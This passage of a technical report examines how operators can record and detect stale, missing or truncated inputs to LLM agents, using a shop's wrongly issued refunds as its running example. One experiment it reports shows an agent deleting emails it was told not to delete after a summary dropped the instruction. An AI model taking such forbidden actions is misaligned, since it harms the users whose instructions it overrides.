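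Judges can also help by ranking several attempts at the same task. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout to find mistakes in agent runs and used it to choose among an agent's attempts. This raised success on a set of computer tasks from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. Ranking attempts wouldn't help with the refund, since the agent would read the same policy each time.

Judges should improve as models do, although the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's automated code reviewer found the Claude Code bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. In Traverse, however, larger models weren't consistently better at finding the first mistake, and Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters, did better than the large general-purpose models it was compared with. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may be considerably better at reading long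 traces.

The staff who check the judge's alarms need to see the current policy, whichever judge the shop uses. If they see only the passage the agent read, they will approve the refund too.

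## What records would reveal stale inputs?

A reviewer of the disputed refund needs to know that the 30-day rule ended on 31 October, but that fact isn't in the passage the agent read. The passage's age is the easiest clue to record, and many data teams already monitor it. An operator learns much more by also recording which version of the document the agent used and when that version applied.

### Age and freshness checks

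The shop's document index was eight days old on 5 November. An alarm for indexes more than two days old would have fired that day, but it would also have fired on 31 October, when the policy was still correct. An alarm set at two weeks would not have fired until 11 November.

The right age limit for a copy depends on how often the fact changes. If a fact changes at random times, on average λ times a day, the probability that a copy made *a* days ago is out of date is 1 − e^(−λa). For a policy that changes twice a year, an eight-day-old copy has about a 4% chance of being out of date, so an alarm at that age would be false about 96% of the time. For a stock count that changes ten times a day, an hour-old copy has a 34% chance of being out of date.

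Machine learning systems had stale inputs long before engineers built agents. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's practice, advises teams to measure how much worse their system performs with a model that is a day, a week or a quarter old. It also warns of silent failures in which a table stops updating and the system that uses it gradually gets worse. Google's app store, Play, once relied on a table that had been stale for six months. Refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%.

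An age check can catch a table like that. The documentation for dbt, a tool for building database tables, describes a *freshness* setting that compares the current time with the time of the newest data in a table. An operator might set a warning at 12 hours and an error at 24. The check shows whether data is still arriving, but not whether it is still true. If the shop rebuilt its index every night from a policy page that nobody had updated, the check would still pass.

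Zinkevich also recommends that every input to a model have an owner and a description of where it came from. Data engineers call a record of data's origins "lineage". An agent's operator needs lineage too, because checking whether a passage is current requires knowing which document it came from.

### When a rule applies and when someone recorded it

To reveal stale inputs, records would need to show the period when each document's statement applies, when the source recorded it, when software copied it into an index or cache, and when the agent read it. Suppose the shop introduced and recorded the 30-day rule on 1 March. Software copied it into the index on 28 October, the rule applied until 31 October, and the agent read it on 5 November, after the rule had expired.

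The first two are easy to confuse. In *Temporal Patterns*, Fowler (2005) describes a company that pays an employee $100 a day and runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate had risen to $211 on 15 February. The correct rate for 25 February was therefore $211, but the company's records showed $100 on that day. A tax inspector who asks about the payment needs both figures.

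Engineers call a database bitemporal if it keeps both histories. When a rule changes, the database adds new entries and keeps the old ones, with the date on which it replaced them. After the change on 1 November, the shop's entries would look like this:

| Refund period | Applies from | Applies until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 March | No end date | 1 March | 1 November |
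| 30 days | 1 March | 31 October | 1 November | – |
| 14 days | 1 November | No end date | 1 November | – |

The shop can now look up the refund period for 5 November in its records as they stood on 28 October and on 5 November. The earlier records show 30 days, and the later ones show 14. The agent got 30 days because the index it used was a copy from 28 October.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same four dates for every entry in an agent's memory. Some of these dates are more reliable than others. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which the database sets the recording times automatically, but the program that saves an entry has to supply the period in which the entry applies.

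Fowler writes that saving a detailed trace of a bill's calculation at the time is often the better way to explain the bill later. An input record serves the same purpose for an agent's decision, so not every operator needs a full bitemporal database.

### An input record and two checks

The shop could save the record below whenever the agent retrieves the refund policy. OpenTelemetry doesn't appear to have fields for a document's version or dates, so the shop would have to add its own.

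| Field | Value on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Source | Refund policy |
| Version | 7 |
| Content hash | 9c41e7 |
| Validity period | From 1 March, no end date |
| Index build time | 28 October, 02:00 |
| Read time | 5 November, 10:14 |

A content hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing a single character almost always changes the code, so a hash can serve as a version number for sources that don't have one. The whole record takes only a few hundred bytes and contains no personal data.

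With this record, the shop can run two checks:

- **Validity check:** does the date of the decision fall within the validity period?
- **Version check:** is the version the agent used the current version at the source?

Both checks need an up-to-date source for comparison, such as the bitemporal table above with a version number for each rule. On 5 November, that table lists the 14-day rule as version 8 and shows that version 7 ended on 31 October.

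| Check | 31 October | 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Validity, with the end date from the index | Passes | Passes |
| Validity, with the end date from the source | Passes | Alarm |
| Version in the index against version at the source | Passes | Alarm |

The validity check misses the error if it relies on the index, because the software built the index before anyone entered an end date, so the 30-day rule never expires there. The check has to look up the end date at the source when the agent makes its decision.

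The other two checks flag no refunds before 1 November and every refund based on the old policy from then on. For this fault, the total variation distance between the logs of sound and faulty requests rises from about 0 to 1. The records also identify each affected refund, which an alarm on average token counts can't do. Software that compared the whole index with the source every hour would find the mismatch early on 1 November, without waiting for a customer, and could rebuild the index.

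The version check and the validity check can disagree when a shop announces a rule in advance. Suppose staff publish version 8 on 20 October, to take effect on 1 November. On 25 October the agent still uses version 7, which is correct, but the version check raises a false alarm. After the rebuild on 28 October the agent reads version 8, and on 30 October it wrongly refuses the return of a 20-day-old purchase. The version check passes, but the validity check raises an alarm because the new rule doesn't apply yet. The version check also raises an alarm when someone only corrects a spelling mistake.

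The validity check must also use the right date. If the 14-day period applied only to purchases made on or after 1 November, the software would have to test the purchase date, 16 October, instead of the decision date.

Both checks also depend on complete records at the source. In Shah and colleagues' experiment on internet standards, a simple lookup would have missed 24 of the 48 outdated citations with half the replacements missing from the record.

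### Notes that an agent writes for itself

A refund policy has an owner who can record its version numbers and dates, but an agent's own notes usually have no such owner. Many memory systems save a timestamp with each note. *Time and Space* (2026) points out, about one such design, that the timestamp doesn't show the period during which the fact in the note is valid.

MemStrata, a commercial memory system, tries to set end dates on its notes automatically, using a replacement rule described in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026). The software splits each new statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the service", "runs on port" and "8080". If a current note has the same subject and relation but a different object, such as "8000", the software gives that note an end date, links it to the new one and leaves it out of later searches.

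Yadav argues that similarity scores can't reveal stale inputs. In 98 labelled pairs, statements that contradicted an earlier one had an average similarity to it of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for statements that restated it. A contradiction can score as high as a restatement because changing a port number, for example, alters less text than rephrasing a sentence.

Yadav then tested MemStrata on software facts that had changed once. A small open model answered questions using the search results. The table shows how often it gave the outdated value.

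| What changed | Plain retrieval | MemStrata |
|---|---|---|
| Code, such as function names | 40% | 3% |
| Configuration settings | 35% | 0% |
| Versions of other software | 15% | 0% |
| Programming interfaces | 35% | 0% |

When the model could decline to answer, outdated answers fell to between 5% and 30% with plain retrieval. A search took about 2.1 seconds with either system. Adding a language model to re-rank or check the results took 16 to 18 seconds, and re-ranking didn't reduce the outdated answers.

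Yadav sells MemStrata, and the test favoured it. The old and new statements differed only in the changed value and carried no dates, so only their order of arrival showed which was newer. MemStrata used that order, but plain retrieval did not. Each test had only 20 to 30 facts, all in simple template sentences. Yadav reports that the extraction step dropped to about 44% on messier text.

Yadav's follow-up, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026), used 130 real changes from GitHub. Plain retrieval led to an outdated answer 36% of the time and MemStrata almost never. However, those 130 were the 18% of fixes that involved a single simple value and that MemStrata's own extraction software could process. Yadav also found a bug in how MemStrata compared values. It ignored capitalization and punctuation, so it treated a change from "/API" to "/api" as a repeat and kept the old value.

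### Independent tests of replacing old facts

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similar rules, though not MemStrata itself, on Wikidata facts such as which team a cyclist rides for. For 468 facts that had changed, plain similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Given the top five results, one open model answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, and 95.9% when each result also showed its year. A rule that overwrote old versions reached 97.9%, with or without years.

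Showing dates therefore did nearly as well as replacing old facts, so MemStrata's advantage looks smaller than it did in Yadav's test, which had no dates. Dates helped much less in the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, but there the model saw only the old document, whereas in Murshed's test the model usually saw both versions and could compare their years.

Models may still use an old fact that matches what they learned in training. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. With the current statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Swapping one unrelated statement for the outdated version reduced accuracy to 44.6% for the smaller model and 87.8% for the larger. Many of the outdated values were true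 in the real world and the "current" ones were invented, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary updates. The researchers recommend retiring old facts or marking them inactive, while keeping their dates.

An end date also has no effect if the search ignores it. In a smaller test by Murshed, the memory system Graphiti marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid, but its default search returned them anyway. That search ranked the current fact first 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the search ranked valid facts first. Mem0, another memory product, returned no validity dates, so an operator couldn't run a validity check on its output.

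Replacement can also fail when software doesn't recognise that two notes describe the same fact. In Murshed's main test, a rule that matched exact names put the current version first for 97.2% of facts when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the share fell to 16.9%.

Looser matching can retire facts that are still true. When the system in *TASK Memory* (2026) matched memories only by their storage address, it wrongly retired 47% of them in a collection about a single subject. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, where a passing cold replaced it. An agent that relied on that memory would have a missing input instead of a stale one.

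The newest report isn't always right. In *MoM* (2026), two reports gave different locations for the same object, with nothing to show which was correct. A store that keeps only the latest report would be right half the time and would show no sign of a conflict. The paper's system kept both reports and flagged the conflict every time. The system in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% and 45.3% on two benchmarks, but left more cases undecided.

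### What dates and versions can't reveal

Emails, chat messages and many web pages have no validity dates. A version check can still work if the software can fetch the source again, but a new hash shows only that something has changed. A person or a model then has to read the new text to find out whether the change affects the decision.

Dates can also be wrong or entered late. Suppose the shop's staff don't enter the 14-day rule until 10 November. On 5 November both checks pass, because the source still lists the 30-day rule as current. Once staff enter the new rule with its true start date, the shop can rerun the validity check on its saved input records and find every refund that broke the rule. The recording date would also show that the late entry caused the errors, so nobody would need to look for a fault in the index.

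A document can become outdated without being edited. A 2020 legal memo that relies on the *Chevron* doctrine passes a version check because it is still the latest version. The law firm would need lineage records that link the memo to the *Chevron* ruling, so that it could flag every dependent document for review when the ruling was overturned.

The same problem affects an agent's notes. In one example from Chao and colleagues, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The two statements have different subjects, so a rule like MemStrata's would keep the cycling note as current. The best model in Chao and colleagues' May 2026 test handled only 55.2% of such cases correctly.

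Finally, an input can be current when the agent reads it and stale by the time the agent acts. If an agent reads a customer's order at 9:00 and issues a refund at 15:00, a colleague may have already refunded the order at noon. The operator can limit this risk by repeating both checks just before any action that is hard to reverse. The order could still change between the check and the refund, so it is safest to have the payment software do the check. The agent would send the version of the order it had read, and the software would reject the refund if the order had changed since.

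## What records would reveal missing or truncated inputs?

The version and validity checks start from a record of something the agent read, so they can't reveal why the shop refunded the same order twice. The page with the earlier refund never reached the agent, so there was no input record to check. To detect a missing input, software needs a statement of what the agent should have received. A list of required items is the strongest kind, because software can check it before the agent acts.

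### Lists of required items

For a refund decision, the shop could require the customer's request, the current refund policy, the purchase date, the order's full refund history and today's date. The software labels each item as it adds it to the context, then compares the labels with the list of required items just before it calls the model. If the search returned no policy, the software can search again or send the request to staff.

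This comparison doesn't need a language model. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes similar checks that use content hashes to confirm which rule files and tool descriptions entered the context. In their test program, recording and checking this step typically took 12.5 microseconds.

A list that required only a refund history would not have stopped the second refund, because the context contained one. The list has to require every page of the history, and the software can confirm that every page is there only if the order tool reports how many exist. Different requests also need different lists. If a parcel never arrived, the return period doesn't matter, so requiring the return policy would cause false alarms.

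Some required items appear only during the conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took long conversations, added instructions that apply to everything the agent does afterwards, such as "don't act until I tell you to", and had software shorten the text. On average, only 17% of the instructions survived. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were open. The commercial GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the setting.

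The researchers then had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list and add that list to the summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the instructions. When a model had to choose between two answers, it picked the one that followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time with the list, and about 54% of the time with only the summary. An operator could use the same list to check that every instruction is still in the context.

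Agents that pass work to each other also need an agreed list of what each hand-off must include. AWS calls a hand-off "a data contract before it is a workflow step". *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined 554 helper agents that searched for the causes of computer faults. Ninety-eight passed on nothing, which looked the same as having found nothing. About half of the 554 had stopped at their step limit. The main agent could tell these cases apart if each hand-off had to state whether the helper had finished and what it had found, even if it had found nothing.

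### Counts from tools

A tool can report how many records it returned and how many exist. If the order tool reported "50 of 63 records", the shop's software could block the refund until the agent had all 63.

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested how disclosing a search tool's limits affected the answers of an AI research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents matching the year 1920, but the tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Jeffries gave three models the same search results with either that message or one that stated the limits. The table shows how often their answers contained claims that were false or that the evidence couldn't support.

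| What the original wording left out | Original wording | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% |
| How much of a document the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |

The change also helped models that reviewed the answers. For each of these two faults, the reviewers accepted the same false answers in all 30 judgments with the original wording and in none with the complete wording.

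Some of the complete wording also included instructions on how to treat the limits, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the count. The agents also couldn't search again, though deployed agents usually can. *TurnCost* (2026) examined what coding agents did after software cut a tool's output and notified them. After notices that included advice on narrowing the query, 76.9% of the next actions narrowed it, compared with 44.0% after notices without advice. Only 50 notices lacked advice, and the two kinds may have appeared in different situations.

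Empty results need more than a count, because a tool may return nothing for several reasons. The shop's order tool could return a status with every result:

| Status | Records returned | Records existing | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0 | The shop has not refunded this order. |
| Partial | 50 | 63 | Nothing until it has the other 13 records |
| Not permitted | 0 | Unknown | Nothing, because the tool couldn't look |
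| Failed | 0 | Unknown | Nothing until a retry succeeds |

Tools often don't distinguish these cases. One of the archive's tools reported that it had "Searched the FULL text" when it had read only the first million characters. In seven of the 14 documents with longer transcripts, at least one word appeared only after that point. Jeffries also found that a tool in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, reported older messages as "not found" when they were outside the period it had searched.

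*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends replacing empty tool output with a message such as "(completed with no output)", so that the model doesn't mistake it for a failure. That message would mislead the agent if the output was empty because the tool lacked permission, as in Wu's backup case. The software should therefore check the tool's status before adding the message.

If a service doesn't report a total, the tool can request one record more than it plans to show. For example, if it plans to show 50 records, requests 51 and receives 51, then the 50 it shows are not the full list. A reported total can also be wrong, because some databases omit records the user isn't allowed to see from both the results and the count. A result of "0 of 0" can therefore mean that access was denied.

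### Logs of cuts and summaries

A trimming log records every time software cuts, summarises or clears part of the context. For the missing page, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Step | Order tool, 5 November, 10:14 |
| Rule | First page only |
| Before | 63 records |
| After | 50 records |
| Removed | Records 51 to 63 |
| Full copy | Link to the stored result |

The order tool itself leaves out the second page, so it would have to write this entry.

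A truncation record should include what was removed as well as how much. In the system Sehgal and colleagues studied, software cut each tool result at a fixed length. Over 720 runs it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls, while a later list in the same results reached it in 4.7%. The number of deleted characters would not have shown which list was missing.

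A format check on the agent's inputs, as strict as the checks operators often run on its outputs, would have rejected all 3,827 shortened results because they were broken JSON. Such a check detects a cut only if it breaks the format. The order tool's first page is valid JSON, so it would pass even if later pages were missing.

Sehgal and colleagues also examined seven software frameworks for building agents. Two had general-purpose functions that cut tool output by position. One kept the first 500 characters, and the other deleted the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. They found only one function that cut at line breaks and notified the model of the cut.

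Summaries are harder to log because they reword the text. Software can check that every order number in the original is still in the summary, but checking that a reworded instruction still means the same thing takes a model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that summaries of real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a rule the user gave in conversation may exist nowhere else.

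A trimming log makes a poor alarm by itself, since agents routinely discard text they no longer need. It is more useful alongside a list of required items, because the operator can set an alarm for when software removes a listed item.

### Where to record the context

If software truncates a tool result before logging it, the log matches what the model read but doesn't show that anything is missing. If it logs the result before truncating it, the log contains text that the model never read. The operator therefore needs to record both the tool's full output and the text as it stands immediately before the model reads it, then compare the two to see what was lost.

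That last point may be on the provider's servers, as it was in the Claude Code bug. A log of the messages that Claude Code sent could have looked complete even though the model never received most of its earlier reasoning. This is an inference, because Anthropic's postmortem doesn't describe the company's logs. A log of the whole request, including its settings, would have shown the instruction to discard reasoning on every turn.

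Anthropic's replies include counts that show operators some of what the servers removed, and a separate token-counting request gives the length before and after clearing. These figures don't identify the cleared results, but the servers remove the oldest first, so an operator who knows the settings can usually work out which ones they removed.

Summaries written on a provider's servers can be harder to inspect. OpenAI returns its compacted history as an encrypted item it calls "opaque", so the operator can't read it to check what it kept. The operator can still save the original history and repeat the most important instructions after each compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests developers write their own summarising instructions if the default summary drops something a later step needs.

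### Sufficiency raters

The items needed to answer an open-ended question may be impossible to list in advance. An operator can instead use a sufficiency rater, a model that classifies whether the context contains enough information to answer the question.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible and definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is enough. The rater doesn't need to know the right answer, so an operator can use this test on live requests.

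The researchers labelled 115 examples by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with them on 93%. The published scores imply that it caught 49 of 53 insufficient contexts and wrongly flagged 4 of 62 sufficient ones. If 200 of 10,000 requests lacked information, a rater with the same error rates would catch about 185 of them and wrongly flag about 630 requests that had enough.

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to study the leading models of 2024. When the context was insufficient, these models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. They also declined less often overall when given retrieved text. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 19%. But the models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, so blocking every flagged request would discard many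 correct answers.

*Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, December 2025) describes a more elaborate method called identify-then-verify. A small model writes five statements of what information is missing, and software picks the one most similar to the others. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then searches the context for that information. The method rates the context as sufficient if GPT-4o finds the information and insufficient if it doesn't. The table compares the method's accuracy with that of a rater based on Joren and colleagues' approach, which also uses GPT-4o.

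| Dataset | Direct rater | Identify-then-verify |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, which combines two facts | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue-Ans, which combines two to four facts | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Questions about BBC articles | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| SQuAD v2, which needs explicit answers | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval, with the answer removed | 78.1% | 57.6% |

The method did worse on the last two datasets because it accepted reasonable inferences where the datasets required an explicit statement. Telling GPT-4o to accept only explicit statements raised the scores to 84.1% and 90.2%. However, every FaithEval context in this test was insufficient, so any stricter rater would tend to score higher there. The paper doesn't report how the stricter setting affects the other three datasets.

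The method is more useful in practice than a yes-or-no rating because the software can use its description of the gap to decide what to search for next. But neither method would be likely to prevent the second refund. The first page of refund records supports the plausible answer that the shop has not refunded the order, and under Joren and colleagues' definition, a context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. A rater would be more likely to notice that records were missing if the context also contained the count "50 of 63 records".

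### Replaying a decision with the missing item restored

Finding that an item was missing doesn't prove that its absence caused the error. The shop can test this by asking the model to decide again from the saved context, with and without the second page. It should run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary, and use a test system that can't send money. If the agent approves every time without the page and refuses every time with it, the missing page caused the second refund. If it approves either way, adding the page won't be enough to fix the error.

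Wang and colleagues ran such a test with an email inbox. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. Before any summarising, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After a summary replaced the conversation, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. When the researchers repeated the instruction after the same summaries, the number fell to 13. The missing instruction therefore explains many of the deletions, but restoring it did not prevent them all.

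Small replay tests can be inconclusive. Sehgal and colleagues reran an analysis of a real system, and the agent named the faulty service in three of six runs with complete tool results and in none of five with truncated results. If truncation had made no difference, all three correct answers would still have fallen among the runs with complete results about 12% of the time. The researchers leave open whether truncation caused the errors.

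A replay should also compare how much work the agent does, because the answers alone may not show the effect of truncated results. In a separate experiment, Sehgal and colleagues' agent found the cause of a fault in 14 of 15 runs with complete results and in all 15 with truncated ones, because it could get the missing information another way. But the typical number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68 when the results were truncated.

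### Removing an item to test the alarms

An operator can also remove an item on purpose and see whether any alarm fires, as Wu did with other faults. The table gives the expected results of five such tests for the refund agent, assuming a simple checklist that covers only whether each item is present.

| Fault | Required-item list | Tool count or status | Trimming log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns no refund policy | Alarm | No alarm | No entry |
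| The order tool returns one page of two | No alarm | Alarm | Entry if the tool logs its own cuts |
| A summary drops the refund history | Alarm | No alarm | Entry |
| The tool lacks permission and returns an empty list | No alarm | Alarm if the tool reports its status | No entry |
| A manager's promise is in an email the agent can't read | No alarm | No alarm | No entry |

The agent must not be able to get the removed information elsewhere. Before removing passages to create incomplete contexts, Jain and Garimella discarded the questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory, which were more than half of those in HotpotQA. The shop could use an invented policy with an unusual return period, such as 23 days, so the agent can't guess it.

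The shop can also use removal tests to help write the required-item list. If the shop removes an item from a sound request and the agent's decision changes, the item probably belongs on the list. Anthropic used the same approach on Claude Code's standing instructions, removing individual lines to measure the effect of each.

Shah and Kathrotia compared several kinds of log on 120 runs with planted faults and 120 runs without faults. Their own system recorded every transfer of information between the tools, the context, the agent's memory and its helpers.

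| What the log contained | Faults detected | False alarms | Faulty step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfers, with automatic checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfers, with automatic and model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

These results provide little evidence about missing inputs in general. Only 20 of the 120 faulty runs involved a summary that dropped an instruction, and most of the rest concerned security or failed attempts to undo an action. The automatic checks missed about ten faults, all of them among those 20 runs and all in summaries that kept the identifiers intact. The researchers also designed both the faults and the records meant to catch them, so detection rates for unexpected faults would probably be lower.

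### Tracing an answer to its inputs

A provenance record links each tool result, summary and note to its source, as well as documents. If an accountant questions the second refund, an engineer can follow these links from the payment to the refund history, and then to a tool result marked "page 1 of 2". In Shah and Kathrotia's test, removing the links between items cut the share of faults traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. The records averaged 524 bytes each.

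The links work only while the original text exists. If an agent saves a note based on a conversation, the operator has to keep that part of the conversation as long as it keeps the note, which may conflict with a plan to delete customer messages early. The note also needs to show who made each claim. Otherwise, "the customer says the parcel never arrived" may become "the parcel never arrived". In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on it.

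Provenance records show which items the agent had, but not which ones affected its answer. Context attribution tries to estimate this, in one method by removing parts of the context, rerunning the model and measuring how much the probability of the original answer falls. If removing the refund history makes an approval much less likely, the approval depended on that history, and an engineer should check whether the history was complete.

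However, removing one item at a time can mislead. If the policy page and a help page both give a 30-day limit, the agent may still approve the refund when only one of them is removed, so neither seems to matter. Software can remove different combinations instead, but this requires more runs. Attribution also can't score an item that was never in the context.

### Items that nobody knew to list

If the manager promises a customer a longer return period by email, the agent can't see the message, and nobody has put such promises on the required-item list. The order tool's counts are complete, and the trimming log has no entry because the software removed nothing. A sufficiency rater sees a policy and a purchase date that together give a clear answer. A replay could show that the promise would have changed the decision, but only after someone had found the email.

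The customer knows about the promise and will probably complain if the agent refuses the refund. The shop can then add staff promises to the list and give the agent access to them. The shop can also search old emails for similar promises and replay those refund decisions. Since customers rarely report undeserved refunds, staff also need to compare some approved refunds with the original records.
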